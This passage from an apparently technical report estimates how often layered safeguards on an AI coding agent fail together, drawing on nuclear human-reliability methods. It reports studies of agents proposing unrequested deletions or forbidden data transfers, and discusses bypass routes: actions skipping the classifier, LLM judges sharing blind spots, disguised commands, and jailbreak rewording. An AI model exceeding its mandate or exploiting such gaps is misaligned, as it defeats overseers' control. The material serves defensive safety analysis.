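Misconfiguration can be common where users choose their own limits. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 5 per cent of active command-line users of Claude Code had a rule allowing any shell command. Another 43 per cent had rules allowing programs such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can run almost any command.

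The analyst can estimate the probability of this kind of failure from the share of time the setting is wrong. Suppose staff mistakenly give the agent deletion rights twice a year, and a weekly audit corrects each mistake after 3.5 days on average. The limit is missing for 7 days in 365, or 1.9 per cent of the time. A daily audit would reduce this to about 0.3 per cent. Both estimates are valid only if dangerous proposals are no more likely while the limit is missing than at other times. If staff tend to widen the agent's permissions just before a big cleanup, the real probability of failure is higher.

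Actions that bypass a safeguard can matter more than how well the safeguard works. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside its project folder without a check by the classifier, and 93 of the 253 actions in Ji and colleagues' test never reached the classifier. The published rates imply that 51 of these were dangerous, so even a perfect classifier would have missed 36 per cent of the dangerous actions.

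A credential that can't delete records might still be able to overwrite them or shorten their retention period. The company should therefore include these routes in the test deletions it runs through each tool to check the event tree, and repeat the tests whenever the agent gains a new tool or permission.

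## Estimating how often human reviewers fail

The 30 per cent failure rate assumed for the reviewer is harder to check than a rule gate's. A company can test its reviewers on labelled cases, but people who expect a test may read more carefully than usual. Reactor engineers had a similar problem with control-room operators, who almost never face a real accident. They addressed it with human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people fail at a defined task under stated conditions.

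### Building an estimate from a base rate

SPAR-H is a widely used method that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC. Boring and Blackman, who worked at the laboratory, explain that it starts from a base error rate and multiplies it by factors for the working conditions. The NRC's guidance sets out five steps:

1. Classify the task as diagnosis (working out what is happening), action (doing something about it) or both. The base rates in the method's 2005 manual are 1 failure in 100 for diagnosis and 1 in 1,000 for action.
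2. Rate eight conditions, each of which has a fixed list of multipliers.
3. Multiply the base rate by the eight multipliers.
4. Adjust the result if an earlier failure makes this one more likely.
5. Apply a minimum value, so that a row of favourable ratings can't produce an absurdly small probability.

Plain multiplication can give a probability above 1. When three or more conditions are unfavourable, SPAR-H therefore uses a corrected formula, in which $b$ is the base rate and $M$ is the product of the multipliers:

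$$p = \frac{bM}{b(M-1)+1}$$

In the example deployment, the reviewer's recognition of an unrequested deletion counts as diagnosis, while clicking "reject" counts as an action. The base failure rate for the action is low enough to ignore here. An analyst might rate the conditions like this.

| Condition | Invented rating for the reviewer | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Enough to read the request | 1 |
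| Stress, including workload | High, with 40 requests a day on top of other work | 2 |
| Complexity | Moderate, because the reviewer has to know what uses the folder | 2 |
| Experience and training | Ordinary | 1 |
| Procedures | Adequate | 1 |
| Information on the screen | Poor, showing the command but not its effect | 10 |
| Fitness for duty | Normal | 1 |
| Work processes | Normal | 1 |

The product is 40, so the estimate is 0.40 ÷ 1.39, or 29 per cent, which is very close to the assumed 30 per cent. The agreement means little, because the ratings are invented too. The estimate would fall to 4 per cent if the analyst rated the screen as adequate, and rise to 67 per cent if the analyst rated it as misleading, which has a multiplier of 50.

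The base rates also describe trained control-room operators, who may differ from people who approve software changes. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) criticises such methods for treating working conditions as fixed multipliers and for analysing one operator at a time. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) asks whether traditional methods can be used at all for people who work with AI. For the example deployment, SPAR-H is probably more useful for showing that the screen matters most than for estimating how often reviewers fail.

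### Tests of people approving agents' actions

Experiments with people give a more direct check. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to each approve or deny 12 requests from an agent. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file it had built from the raw invoices. The recipient and file name looked fine. Four groups of 20 volunteers saw different amounts of information.

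| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, linked in a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

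The assumed 30 per cent lies between the last two rows, so it applies to a reviewer with much better information than a typical approval prompt provides. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The extra benefit of linking them is uncertain, since the 95 per cent interval for the adjusted difference runs from about 20 percentage points better to 4 points worse.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40 per cent of the actions that went beyond the request, and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

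One of the seven closely resembles the initiating event in the example. The agent sought approval for an unrequested, permanent deletion of an old work timesheet, and 12 of 34 people approved (35 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 20 to 54 per cent). Approval varied widely between actions. In the same group, 88 per cent approved an unrequested phone call to the airport, while 21 per cent approved a public post about the user's travels. A failure rate averaged over such different actions would be a poor estimate for deletions.

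In both experiments, the reviewers met bad requests often, whereas the reviewer in the example deployment almost never does.

### One dangerous action in 80,000 approvals

Suppose the automated checks let through 1.25 per cent of the ten dangerous proposals made each year. The reviewer would then see one every eight years on average. If the reviewer handles about 10,000 requests a year, about one in 80,000 is dangerous. Somebody who held the job for three years would have only a 31 per cent chance of seeing one.

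People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools among pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the displays contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 in 100 did. The reviewer's targets are 800 times rarer than that, and reading a request differs from scanning a picture, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

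In the closest test with an AI agent, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers each work through a coding session in which one permission prompt had been replaced with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. At 40 requests a day, the company's reviewer would reach their 50th prompt on the second day.

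These testers may have been less careful than a company's own staff because they worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and had no data to lose. Each encountered only one planted command, so the study can't separate the effects of rarity, fatigue and indifference. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making its automated classifier the default. Even so, a failure rate of 86 per cent for obvious dangers suggests that 30 per cent is too low for a reviewer who encounters a subtle one every eight years.

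Approval rates from everyday use are weaker evidence. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, but most prompts are probably harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Approval rates are more informative when combined with signs of how much effort reviewers make. In the code reviews that Yu and colleagues studied, people whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote about half a comment less per review, while people with stable approval rates showed no such drop.

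The rarity of dangerous requests is still a poor reason to remove the automated checks. Without them, a reviewer with a 30 per cent failure rate would let three deletions through each year, whereas a reviewer who approved everything would let through 0.125 a year with the checks in place.

### When the reviewer sees an earlier verdict

The approval screen might show "Model judge: no risk found" above the request. If the judge is wrong, this message could make the reviewer more likely to be wrong too. An older method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), has a way to calculate this effect. It was designed for successive human tasks, so applying it to a machine's verdict and a person's decision is an analogy.

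THERP has five levels of dependence between two tasks. The analyst chooses a level based on how closely the tasks are related in function, place and time. Each level converts $k$, the chance of failing the later task if the two are independent, into the chance of failing it after the earlier task has failed.

| Dependence | Formula | Reviewer with $k$ = 30% | Reviewer with $k$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
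| Zero | $k$ | 30% | 1% |
| Low | $(1+19k)/20$ | 33.5% | 6% |
| Moderate | $(1+6k)/7$ | 40% | 15% |
| High | $(1+k)/2$ | 65% | 50.5% |
| Complete | $1$ | 100% | 100% |

Each formula is a weighted average of $k$ and certain failure, which has a weight of 5 per cent at the low level of dependence, 14.3 per cent at the moderate level and 50 per cent at the high level. Dependence therefore makes the most difference to a reviewer who rarely fails alone. Even low dependence raises a 1 per cent failure rate to about 6 per cent.

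Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that these weights never had a documented basis. The THERP handbook itself recommended revising them when data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over 40 years. Yang and Park show how to estimate the weight, $a$, from counts. If the earlier task fails $w$ times and both tasks fail $m$ times, then

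$$a = \frac{m - wk}{w(1-k)}.$$

A test of the formula on students operating a simulated reactor gave weights from 20 to 100 per cent for eight pairs of tasks. Each weight came from only one or two joint failures, so the values are very uncertain.

The company could collect better data by testing reviewers on its own approval screen. Suppose it shows them 200 test deletions that the judge wrongly passed. Reviewers who see the judge's verdict approve 90 of them, while a similar group who don't see it approve 60. Then $k$ is 60 ÷ 200, or 0.30, and $a$ is (90 − 60) ÷ (200 × 0.70), or 21 per cent, which lies between moderate and high dependence. The event tree needs only the observed conditional failure probability, which is 90 ÷ 200, or 45 per cent. Comparing the groups also shows how much hiding the verdict would reduce wrong approvals, in this example from 45 to 30 per cent.

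In IDHEAS, a newer NRC method, the analyst works out how the first failure changes the circumstances of the next task, then recalculates the probability that the task fails under those circumstances. For example, a false "no risk found" changes what the reviewer knows, so the analyst would reconsider the rating for information on the screen.

Leaning too heavily on a machine's judgement is called automation bias. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a paper for a July conference on probabilistic safety assessment, warns that AI could gradually make nuclear safety reviewers check less for themselves. The paper anticipates such failures and does not measure them, because this use of AI is still uncommon. Its figures come from earlier research, mostly in medicine:

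- Junior doctors interpreted heart tracings correctly 57 per cent of the time, but only 48 per cent when they used a computer system that researchers had deliberately made inaccurate.
- In a randomised study across 13 US states, an accurate AI model raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased model's output made no statistically significant difference.
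- In several other studies, clinicians changed a correct answer to an incorrect one after automated advice in 6 to 11 per cent of cases.

The results for faulty advice are the relevant ones for the reviewer's branch, because a dangerous change reaches the reviewer only if the judge has failed to block it. Unless the judge escalated the change, any verdict the reviewer sees is therefore wrong, even though an accurate judge may help with the other 79,999 requests.

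People and machines can also miss the same dangers without influencing each other, probably because some commands look harmless to both. Anthropic's testers, who did not have the classifier's verdicts, refused 137 of the 937 commands that it blocked (15 per cent) but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed (5 per cent). When the classifier missed a command, the testers therefore also failed about 95 per cent of the time, with an interval of 89 to 98 per cent.

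### How much credit to give the reviewer

The main argument for human review is that people and machines make different mistakes. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) notes that people miss hazards because of tiredness or narrow attention, which don't affect a language model in the same way. In its example, a person catches 80 per cent of hazards and an AI system catches 70 per cent. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.20 × 0.30, or 6 per cent, of hazards. Radpour warns that the benefit shrinks if people defer to the machine. Under THERP's high dependence, the person would miss 60 per cent of the hazards that the AI missed, so both would miss 18 per cent of all hazards.

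A reviewer may also know something that no automated check could detect, such as a colleague's plan to use an apparently abandoned folder next week. Despite its testers' poor results, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The favourable figures may overstate how well the reviewer would perform, because they come from tests with frequent dangers or good information, and the example deployment may have neither. Until the company has its own data, the analyst could calculate the result with failure rates of both 30 and 95 per cent. At the lower rate, about 0.04 of the 0.125 dangerous changes that reach the reviewer each year would run, so the reviewer would reduce the number of deletions by more than two-thirds. At the higher rate, about 0.12 would run, and the reviewer would hardly reduce deletions at all.

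The effect of review also depends on what reviewers can do. In *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026) simulated a security team whose analysts could dismiss machine-generated alerts. Each analyst confirmed 90 per cent of real attacks. When analysts reviewed all alerts instead of 12 per cent of them, the false-alarm rate fell from 12.6 to 0.7 per cent, but detection also fell from 97.1 to 88.5 per cent.

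In the example deployment, a block by the gate or the judge is final, so the reviewer can only add protection. If the company let the reviewer overrule blocks, all ten dangerous proposals could reach them. At a 30 per cent failure rate, three deletions a year would run, the same number as with no automated checks.

### Changing the conditions of review

Fewer requests should leave more attention for each one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* treats attention as a limited budget, and every escalation uses some of it, even when the action is routine. An agent can make fewer requests if it is allowed to act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites a figure from Anthropic that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84 per cent. If the company achieved the same reduction,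 the reviewer would handle 1,600 requests a year, but only 1 in 12,800 would be dangerous.

Sending people fewer approval requests may not be enough to make them more careful. In one of Yan's groups, a model allowed eight routine actions and escalated the other ten to participants, including all seven unrequested ones. Participants approved 46 per cent of the unrequested actions, compared with 40 per cent in the group that decided on all 18 actions. The difference could be due to chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that people examine escalated actions more closely.

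Another group set their own rules in advance and received an average of 10.9 prompts. They approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions they were asked about. That figure excludes people whose rules had already blocked or allowed the action, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

**Better evidence** has stronger support. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, linked evidence more than halved unsafe approvals compared with a short description. For 10,000 requests a year, the median review times suggest that switching to linked evidence would raise the reviewer's workload from about 45 hours to about 92. Reviewers with linked evidence also rejected 14 per cent of harmless requests, up from 8 per cent with the short description, though reviewers who rarely see dangerous requests might reject fewer. When the violation depended on several earlier steps, reviewers did no better with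 linked evidence than with the full log, approving 7 of 30 such requests with either.

The judge's verdict can mislead reviewers. Stein recommends that a qualified person form an initial assessment of the most serious findings before seeing the AI's output. The company could hide the verdict on large deletions until the reviewer has recorded a decision.

Planted test cases make dangerous requests less rare and let the company measure the reviewer's failure rate. If the company planted one in every 200 requests, the reviewer would see about 50 a year. If the reviewer approved 15 of the 50, the estimated failure rate would be 30 per cent, with an interval of 18 to 45 per cent. The planted requests must not be able to run, even if the reviewer approves them. The company should plant deletions that both automated checks miss, since these are the ones the reviewer has to catch.

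The rate measured with planted cases would apply only while the planting continued, because dangerous requests would become rare again once it stopped. Stein recommends tracking how many planted errors reviewers detect, since a falling rate could reveal growing reliance on the AI. Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", giving reactor operators a random mixture of good and bad AI advice to keep them alert. Yu and colleagues propose a second check on long unbroken runs of approvals, but in this deployment even a perfect reviewer would produce very long runs. Planted cases would distinguish that reviewer from one who approves everything without checking.

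**An enforced delay**, such as disabling the "approve" button for 30 seconds, has the least evidence to support it. Hossain and colleagues' participants took longer with the full log than with the linked evidence, yet approved more unsafe requests. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours as reviewers gained experience, even though they commented less. The requests were probably waiting in a queue for most of that time. A 30-second delay on every request would take up about 83 hours of the company's time a year. A delay on only the 200 or so large deletions would take up less than two hours, and the reviewer could use the time to check what the folder contains.

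## Testing whether safeguards fail together

In Yang's tests, a judge running on Anthropic's Claude Opus failed to block 61 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 10.9 per cent. A second judge, running on Claude Sonnet, failed to block 107, or 19.1 per cent. Both judges missed the same 53 actions. If their failures had been independent, the expected overlap would have been the product of the two rates, 2.1 per cent, or about 12 actions.

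The multiplication went wrong because 19.1 per cent is Sonnet's miss rate over all the dangerous actions. If Opus reads each action first, Sonnet can make a difference only to the 61 that Opus didn't block. Sonnet missed 53 of those, or 87 per cent, and 10.9 per cent × 87 per cent gives the right answer. In general,

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ fail}) = P(A \text{ fails}) \times P(B \text{ fails} \mid A \text{ failed}),$$

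where the vertical bar means "given that". With more safeguards, each further factor is conditional on all the earlier failures. Multiplying rates from separate tests gives the same answer only if the failures are independent, which means that one safeguard's failure doesn't change the chance that the next one fails.

### When one cause defeats both safeguards

Safeguards can fail together because they share something that breaks. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a study of safety at the Large Hadron Collider, gives a simple formula for two safeguards:

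$$P(\text{both fail}) = q_{cc} + (1 - q_{cc})\,q_1 q_2.$$

Here $q_{cc}$ is the probability that a common cause defeats both safeguards when they are needed. $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities that each safeguard fails from a cause specific to it when the common cause is absent.

Suppose a rule gate and a judge each fail for their own reasons in 1 of 100 dangerous proposals, and in 1 of 1,000 the harness runs the command without showing it to either. These rates are invented and much better than any in Yang's tests. Both checks then fail with probability 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.0011. If they failed only independently, the probability would be 0.0001, so bypassing both checks through the harness makes a joint failure about eleven times as likely.

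Testing each check separately could easily miss this problem, because the common cause raises each check's failure rate only from 1 to 1.1 per cent. The common cause also changes which improvements are worth making.

| Change | Joint failures per million dangerous proposals |
|---|---|
| None | 1,100 |
| Each check fails half as often for its own reasons | 1,025 |
| A third check, as good as the others, depends on the same harness | 1,001 |
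| The harness skips the checks half as often | 600 |

Analysts often know how often a safeguard fails in total but not how often a common cause is responsible. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) follows the usual practice of dividing each failure rate into an independent part and a common-cause part. The beta factor, $\beta$, is the common-cause part as a fraction of the total. If two similar safeguards each have a total failure probability $q$, then

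$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta q + \big((1-\beta)\,q\big)^2.$$

In the example above, $q$ is about 0.011 and $\beta$ is 0.001 ÷ 0.011, or about 9 per cent.

When there are too few joint failures to count, engineers can estimate $\beta$ from a scorecard. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022), which deals with control systems in nuclear power stations, describes one with eight categories. The analyst grades each category, adds up the points and divides the total by 51,000 to get $\beta$, which ranges from 0.001 with the best grade in every category to 0.3 with the worst. If two safeguards each fail 1 per cent of the time, they would fail together about 0.011 per cent of the time at the best grades and 0.3 per cent at the worst.

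The scorecard was designed for reactor equipment, so it gives little guidance about two language models. A company also doesn't need the scorecard for automated checks if it can run both checks on the same dangerous actions and count how many get past both.

### How many layers two checks are worth

Yang tested whether one rule gate and four judges fail together. The judges ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three Anthropic models, Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Each check judged the same 1,119 labelled actions, including 560 that a check should block. The judges read the actions without the written descriptions, and nobody adapted the actions to get past the checks.

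To compare combinations, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers":

$$n = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}.$$

$P_{\text{joint}}$ is the share of dangerous actions that every check missed, and $g$ is the geometric mean of the checks' separate miss rates. The result is the number of independent checks, each with miss rate $g$, that would let through the same share of dangerous actions.

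For example, Opus missed 10.9 per cent of the 560 actions and Haiku missed 13.6 per cent, so the geometric mean of their miss rates, $g$, is √(0.109 × 0.136), or 12.2 per cent. Two independent checks with that miss rate would both miss 1.5 per cent of the actions. Opus and Haiku both missed 35 actions, or 6.25 per cent, so together they are equivalent to ln 0.0625 ÷ ln 0.122, or 1.32, independent layers.

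Two checks that missed exactly the same actions would count as one layer. If their miss rates differ, the minimum is slightly more than one layer, because the joint miss rate can't exceed that of the better check. With escalations treated as misses, this minimum ranges from 1.01 to 1.17 for the pairs below.

| Pair | Joint misses expected if independent | Joint misses observed | Equivalent layers |
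|---|---|---|---|
| Opus and Sonnet | 11.7 | 53 | 1.22 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 14.5 | 52 | 1.30 |
| Haiku and Opus | 8.3 | 35 | 1.32 |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 7.5 | 31 | 1.34 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 6.0 | 27 | 1.34 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 10.5 | 32 | 1.44 |
| Rule gate and Haiku | 10.6 | 14 | 1.86 |
| Rule gate and GPT-5.5 | 7.7 | 10 | 1.88 |
| Rule gate and Sonnet | 14.9 | 14 | 2.03 |
| Rule gate and Opus | 8.5 | 7 | 2.09 |

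A pair of judges gave as much protection as 1.22 to 1.44 independent layers, while the rule gate and one judge gave as much as 1.86 to 2.09. A value above 2 means that the pair shared fewer misses than independence predicts. All four judges together missed 19 actions, more than the rule gate and any single judge missed together, so adding three more judges to the first would have protected the company less than adding the rule gate.

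Using judges from different vendors helped little. Pairs that included GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than the all-Anthropic pairs, but Yang had collected GPT-5.5's verdicts under different and poorly recorded conditions. Pairing a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, with each of the other judges gave the equivalent of 1.26 to 1.34 layers, and pairing it with the rule gate gave 1.83. These figures come from 431 of the dangerous actions.

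The pattern also held in a repeat with fixed model versions, although Sonnet's misses fell from 107 to 31. Pairs of judges still amounted to 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rule gate paired with a judge amounted to 1.88 to 2.18. A single check's miss rate seems to change much more easily than the overlap between checks.

The rule gate's advantage was smaller on the 558 risky snippets that another team collected. On a scale from 0 for complete overlap to 1 for independence, pairs of the gate and a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, down from 0.86 to 1.10 on Yang's own actions. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. A company that finds its safeguards nearly independent on one kind of work should therefore measure again before relying on that independence for another kind.

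The number of layers also doesn't measure how good the checks are. On the external test set, where the rule gate missed more than half of the dangerous actions, a rule gate and a judge outperformed two judges in only 1 of 12 comparisons.

### Better rules that added nothing

A company might try to improve its rule gate by adding patterns. Yang tested a pack of extra rules for cloud services, which cut the gate's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent. To measure how much this helped the whole stack, Yang counted the actions that each of the four possible groups of three judges missed but an additional check caught.

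| Check added to three judges | Its own miss rate | Extra catches, summed over the four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Rule gate | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule gate with the cloud pack | 11.1% | 86 |
| A fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The cloud pack added nothing, because the groups of judges had missed none of the actions it newly caught. The crude list contributed something even though it missed six out of seven dangerous actions. The cloud pack was only one rule pack, so others may do better, especially if their authors start from a list of the actions that the judges miss.

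### Hard cases

Fitting the common-cause formula to the results for Opus and Haiku would require a common cause that defeats both judges in about 5.8 per cent of dangerous actions. This would account for roughly half of each judge's misses, which is above the scorecard's maximum of 30 per cent. But no single component obviously broke in those cases, and some actions may just be hard to recognise as dangerous.

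Suppose 90 per cent of dangerous actions are easy to detect, and each of two judges misses 2 per cent of them. The other 10 per cent are hard to detect, and each judge misses 80 per cent of those. Within each group, the judges' misses are independent. Each judge misses 9.8 per cent of dangerous actions overall, so multiplying the two overall rates predicts that about 1 per cent will get past both. The actual figure is 0.90 × 0.02² + 0.10 × 0.80², or 6.4 per cent. Yang credits Eckhardt and Lee with showing in 1985 that differences in difficulty are enough to make separately developed programs fail together.

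Knight and Leveson found such joint failures in a well-known 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Engineers had hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on each answer. The experiment tested whether the versions would fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

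Each version first had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If two versions each failed on 1 input in 1,000, and their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in the whole experiment. Yet on some inputs, eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, in a conclusion quoted by the embedded-systems writer Jack Ganssle on his blog.

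The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest. Supporters of the voting method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. The result covers only one program, but it clearly shows that people working separately can still produce software that fails on the same inputs.

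Yang tried to measure how much of the judges' overlap came from difficulty. For each pair of judges, an action's difficulty score was the share of the other checks that missed it. Difficulty explained between 31.8 and 61.8 per cent of the excess joint misses, depending on whether the score included the rule gate and how escalations were counted. Yang concludes that the share can't be determined from the data, and that the unexplained part is not evidence of some other shared weakness.

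Yang also tested whether commands disguised by encoding or other means would fool several judges at once. Two judges missed the same command less often when it was disguised, but this comparison included at most three joint misses on disguised commands.

The best safeguard to add next depends on why the judges miss the same harmful commands. If they miss them because the commands look harmless, another judge reading the same text will probably miss them too. Running each command in an isolated copy of the system and checking the result would provide different information.

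### Evidence from jailbreak defences

The closest earlier measurement that Yang cites concerns jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to produce harmful answers it would normally refuse. In the current version of that study, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven defences around a language model and attacked each one separately with 100 harmful requests, rewording the prompts to get past it.

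The strongest defence, a separate model that classifies prompts and responses, blocked almost everything. For the other six, the correlations between the requests that got past each pair ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack on the undefended model had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of defences was measurably above that, so these correlations don't show that the defences share weaknesses. Adjusting for how easily each request succeeded without any defence removed 71 per cent of the association.

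Yang notes that the judges' correlations match the range of 0.30 to 0.75 in an earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study. The match is weaker support than it seems, because Alotaibi and Ahmed now say that the attacker gave each defence different prompts, although the earlier version described the defences as failing on the same inputs. An event tree needs safeguards to be compared on the same inputs, and Yang's judges did all read the same actions.

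Testing every defence on the same inputs can also produce misleading correlations. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every defence the same 800 attack prompts, two defences had a correlation of 1.0 only because neither blocked anything. They recommend including a run with no defence in every such comparison. If a defence lets through the same requests as the undefended model, its correlation with other defences is not evidence of how it works.

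They also attacked six of the seven defences as one system, leaving out the strongest. In separate tests, 47 per cent of requests had got past all six, but 57 per cent got past the combined system. All seven defences combined refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, including 23 that none had refused on its own. Some defences alter the prompt or the model's instructions, so later defences receive input that they did not receive in the separate tests.

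In the example deployment, the rule gate doesn't alter the action before the judge reads it, so the company may see less of this effect. But showing the judge's verdict on the approval screen changes the information the reviewer sees. The company should therefore run its labelled actions through each safeguard separately and through the whole sequence, in the order the safeguards will act.

Overlap can also depend on the attacker. The strongest defence let through 3 per cent of requests under one method of attack but 19 per cent under another, although the second method made only a thirtieth as many attempts. This is another reason to use a separate tree to analyse deletions started by an attacker.

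### Finding no link is weaker than proving independence

The rule gate's misses look close to independent of the judges' misses, but Yang did not establish this. Yang tested whether a judge's odds of missing an action (misses divided by catches) changed by less than a factor of two when the rule gate had also missed it. To pass, the 90 per cent interval for the ratio of the odds had to lie between 0.5 and 2.

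| Judge paired with the rule gate | 90 per cent interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.70 to 2.74 |
| Haiku | 0.81 to 2.61 |
| Opus | 0.34 to 1.62 |
| Sonnet | 0.51 to 1.59 |

These intervals count escalations as misses. Only Sonnet's interval falls within the limits, and its result was no longer significant after Yang corrected for testing four pairs. No pair passed when escalations were counted as stops. Yang also tried a looser limit based on the size of the correlation, but a pair of judges that clearly failed together also passed it, so passing it was weak evidence that a pair doesn't fail together.

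An event tree doesn't require the safeguards to fail independently. It needs the judge's miss rate on the actions that the rule gate failed to block. Opus missed 7 of those 78 actions, or 9 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 18 per cent. Seven of all 560 actions therefore got past both the gate and the judge. This is the 1.25 per cent used earlier to calculate how rarely the reviewer would see a dangerous request, and its interval is 0.5 to 2.6 per cent.

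Direct measurement becomes impractical when joint failures are very rare. By the rule of three, showing that two checks miss the same dangerous action less than once in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tests without a joint miss. Butler and Finelli make this argument about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for independence aren't strong enough to replace experiments.

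### What the separate rates can guarantee

A company may know each safeguard's failure rate without having tested any of them together. It can still calculate a worst case, but the formula depends on whether every safeguard has to work or any one of them is enough.

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) consider a care robot with three layers of protection that must all hold. The first checks that the plan follows the user's wishes and the rules, the second that the surroundings are suitable, and the third that the robot's movements are safe. The layers' illustrative probabilities of success are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, respectively.

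The worst case is that the failures never overlap. Something then goes wrong with probability 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.23, which leaves 0.77. The same bound is usually written as

$$0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 - 2 = 0.77.$$

If the failures were independent, the result would be 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92, or about 0.787, so assuming independence makes little difference here. The best possible result is 0.90, when the failures overlap as much as they can.

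In the example deployment, by contrast, any one safeguard can prevent a lasting loss, so the worst case is that their failures overlap as much as possible. Three safeguards with those success rates would all fail with probability 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.0004 if their failures were independent. Without independence, the probability could be as high as 0.05, the failure rate of the best safeguard, which is 125 times as high. The company could not use the 0.77 bound to estimate this risk.

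The gap between the risks from independent and correlated failures grows with the number of safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail with a probability of 1 in 10 billion. If they are perfectly correlated, the probability is still 1 in 10, and the other nine techniques add no protection.

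Testing even one pair of safeguards together can tighten the bound. Suppose the company has separately measured failure rates of 13.9 per cent for the rule gate, 10.9 per cent for the judge, 30 per cent for the reviewer and 5 per cent for the backup. Each figure in the table is the probability that a dangerous proposal leads to an unrecovered deletion.

| What the company knows about dependence | Probability that all four fail |
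|---|---|
| All four are independent | 0.023% |
| Nothing | at most 5% |
| The gate and the judge both miss 1.25% of dangerous actions | at most 1.25% |

The bound falls by three-quarters because all four safeguards can't fail together more often than the gate and the judge do. The remaining gap comes from the reviewer and the backup. Testing them with planted requests that both automated checks have missed would narrow the gap further.

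Bensalem and colleagues also multiply conditional probabilities. In their example, the first layer removes some plans that would have caused trouble later, so the later layers have higher success rates than they would separately, and the overall probability of success rises to 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or 0.857. Filtering can have the opposite effect when all the checks look for the same danger. The rule gate and the judge remove the deletions that are easy to recognise, leaving the reviewer with the hard ones.

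### A checklist of shared causes

Using very different safeguards helps, but it doesn't guarantee that they fail independently. Sakharov points out that several monitoring systems at the Large Hadron Collider, each measuring something different, may all rely on the same equipment to dump the beam. The rule gate, the judge and the reviewer likewise work in different ways but all depend on the harness.

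Safeguards can fail together because of shared conditions as well as shared components. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques, methods meant to ensure that AI systems don't cause harm, with seven conditions in which such techniques might fail. They tentatively concluded that many of the conditions could make several techniques fail. The analysis is theoretical and doesn't estimate how often this would happen. One of the conditions is that developers are unwilling to accept a "safety tax", such as a loss of performance. A company could have a similar problem if staff switched off several checks to finish an urgent migration.

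The analyst can go through the following list for every pair of safeguards, and for the agent and each safeguard.

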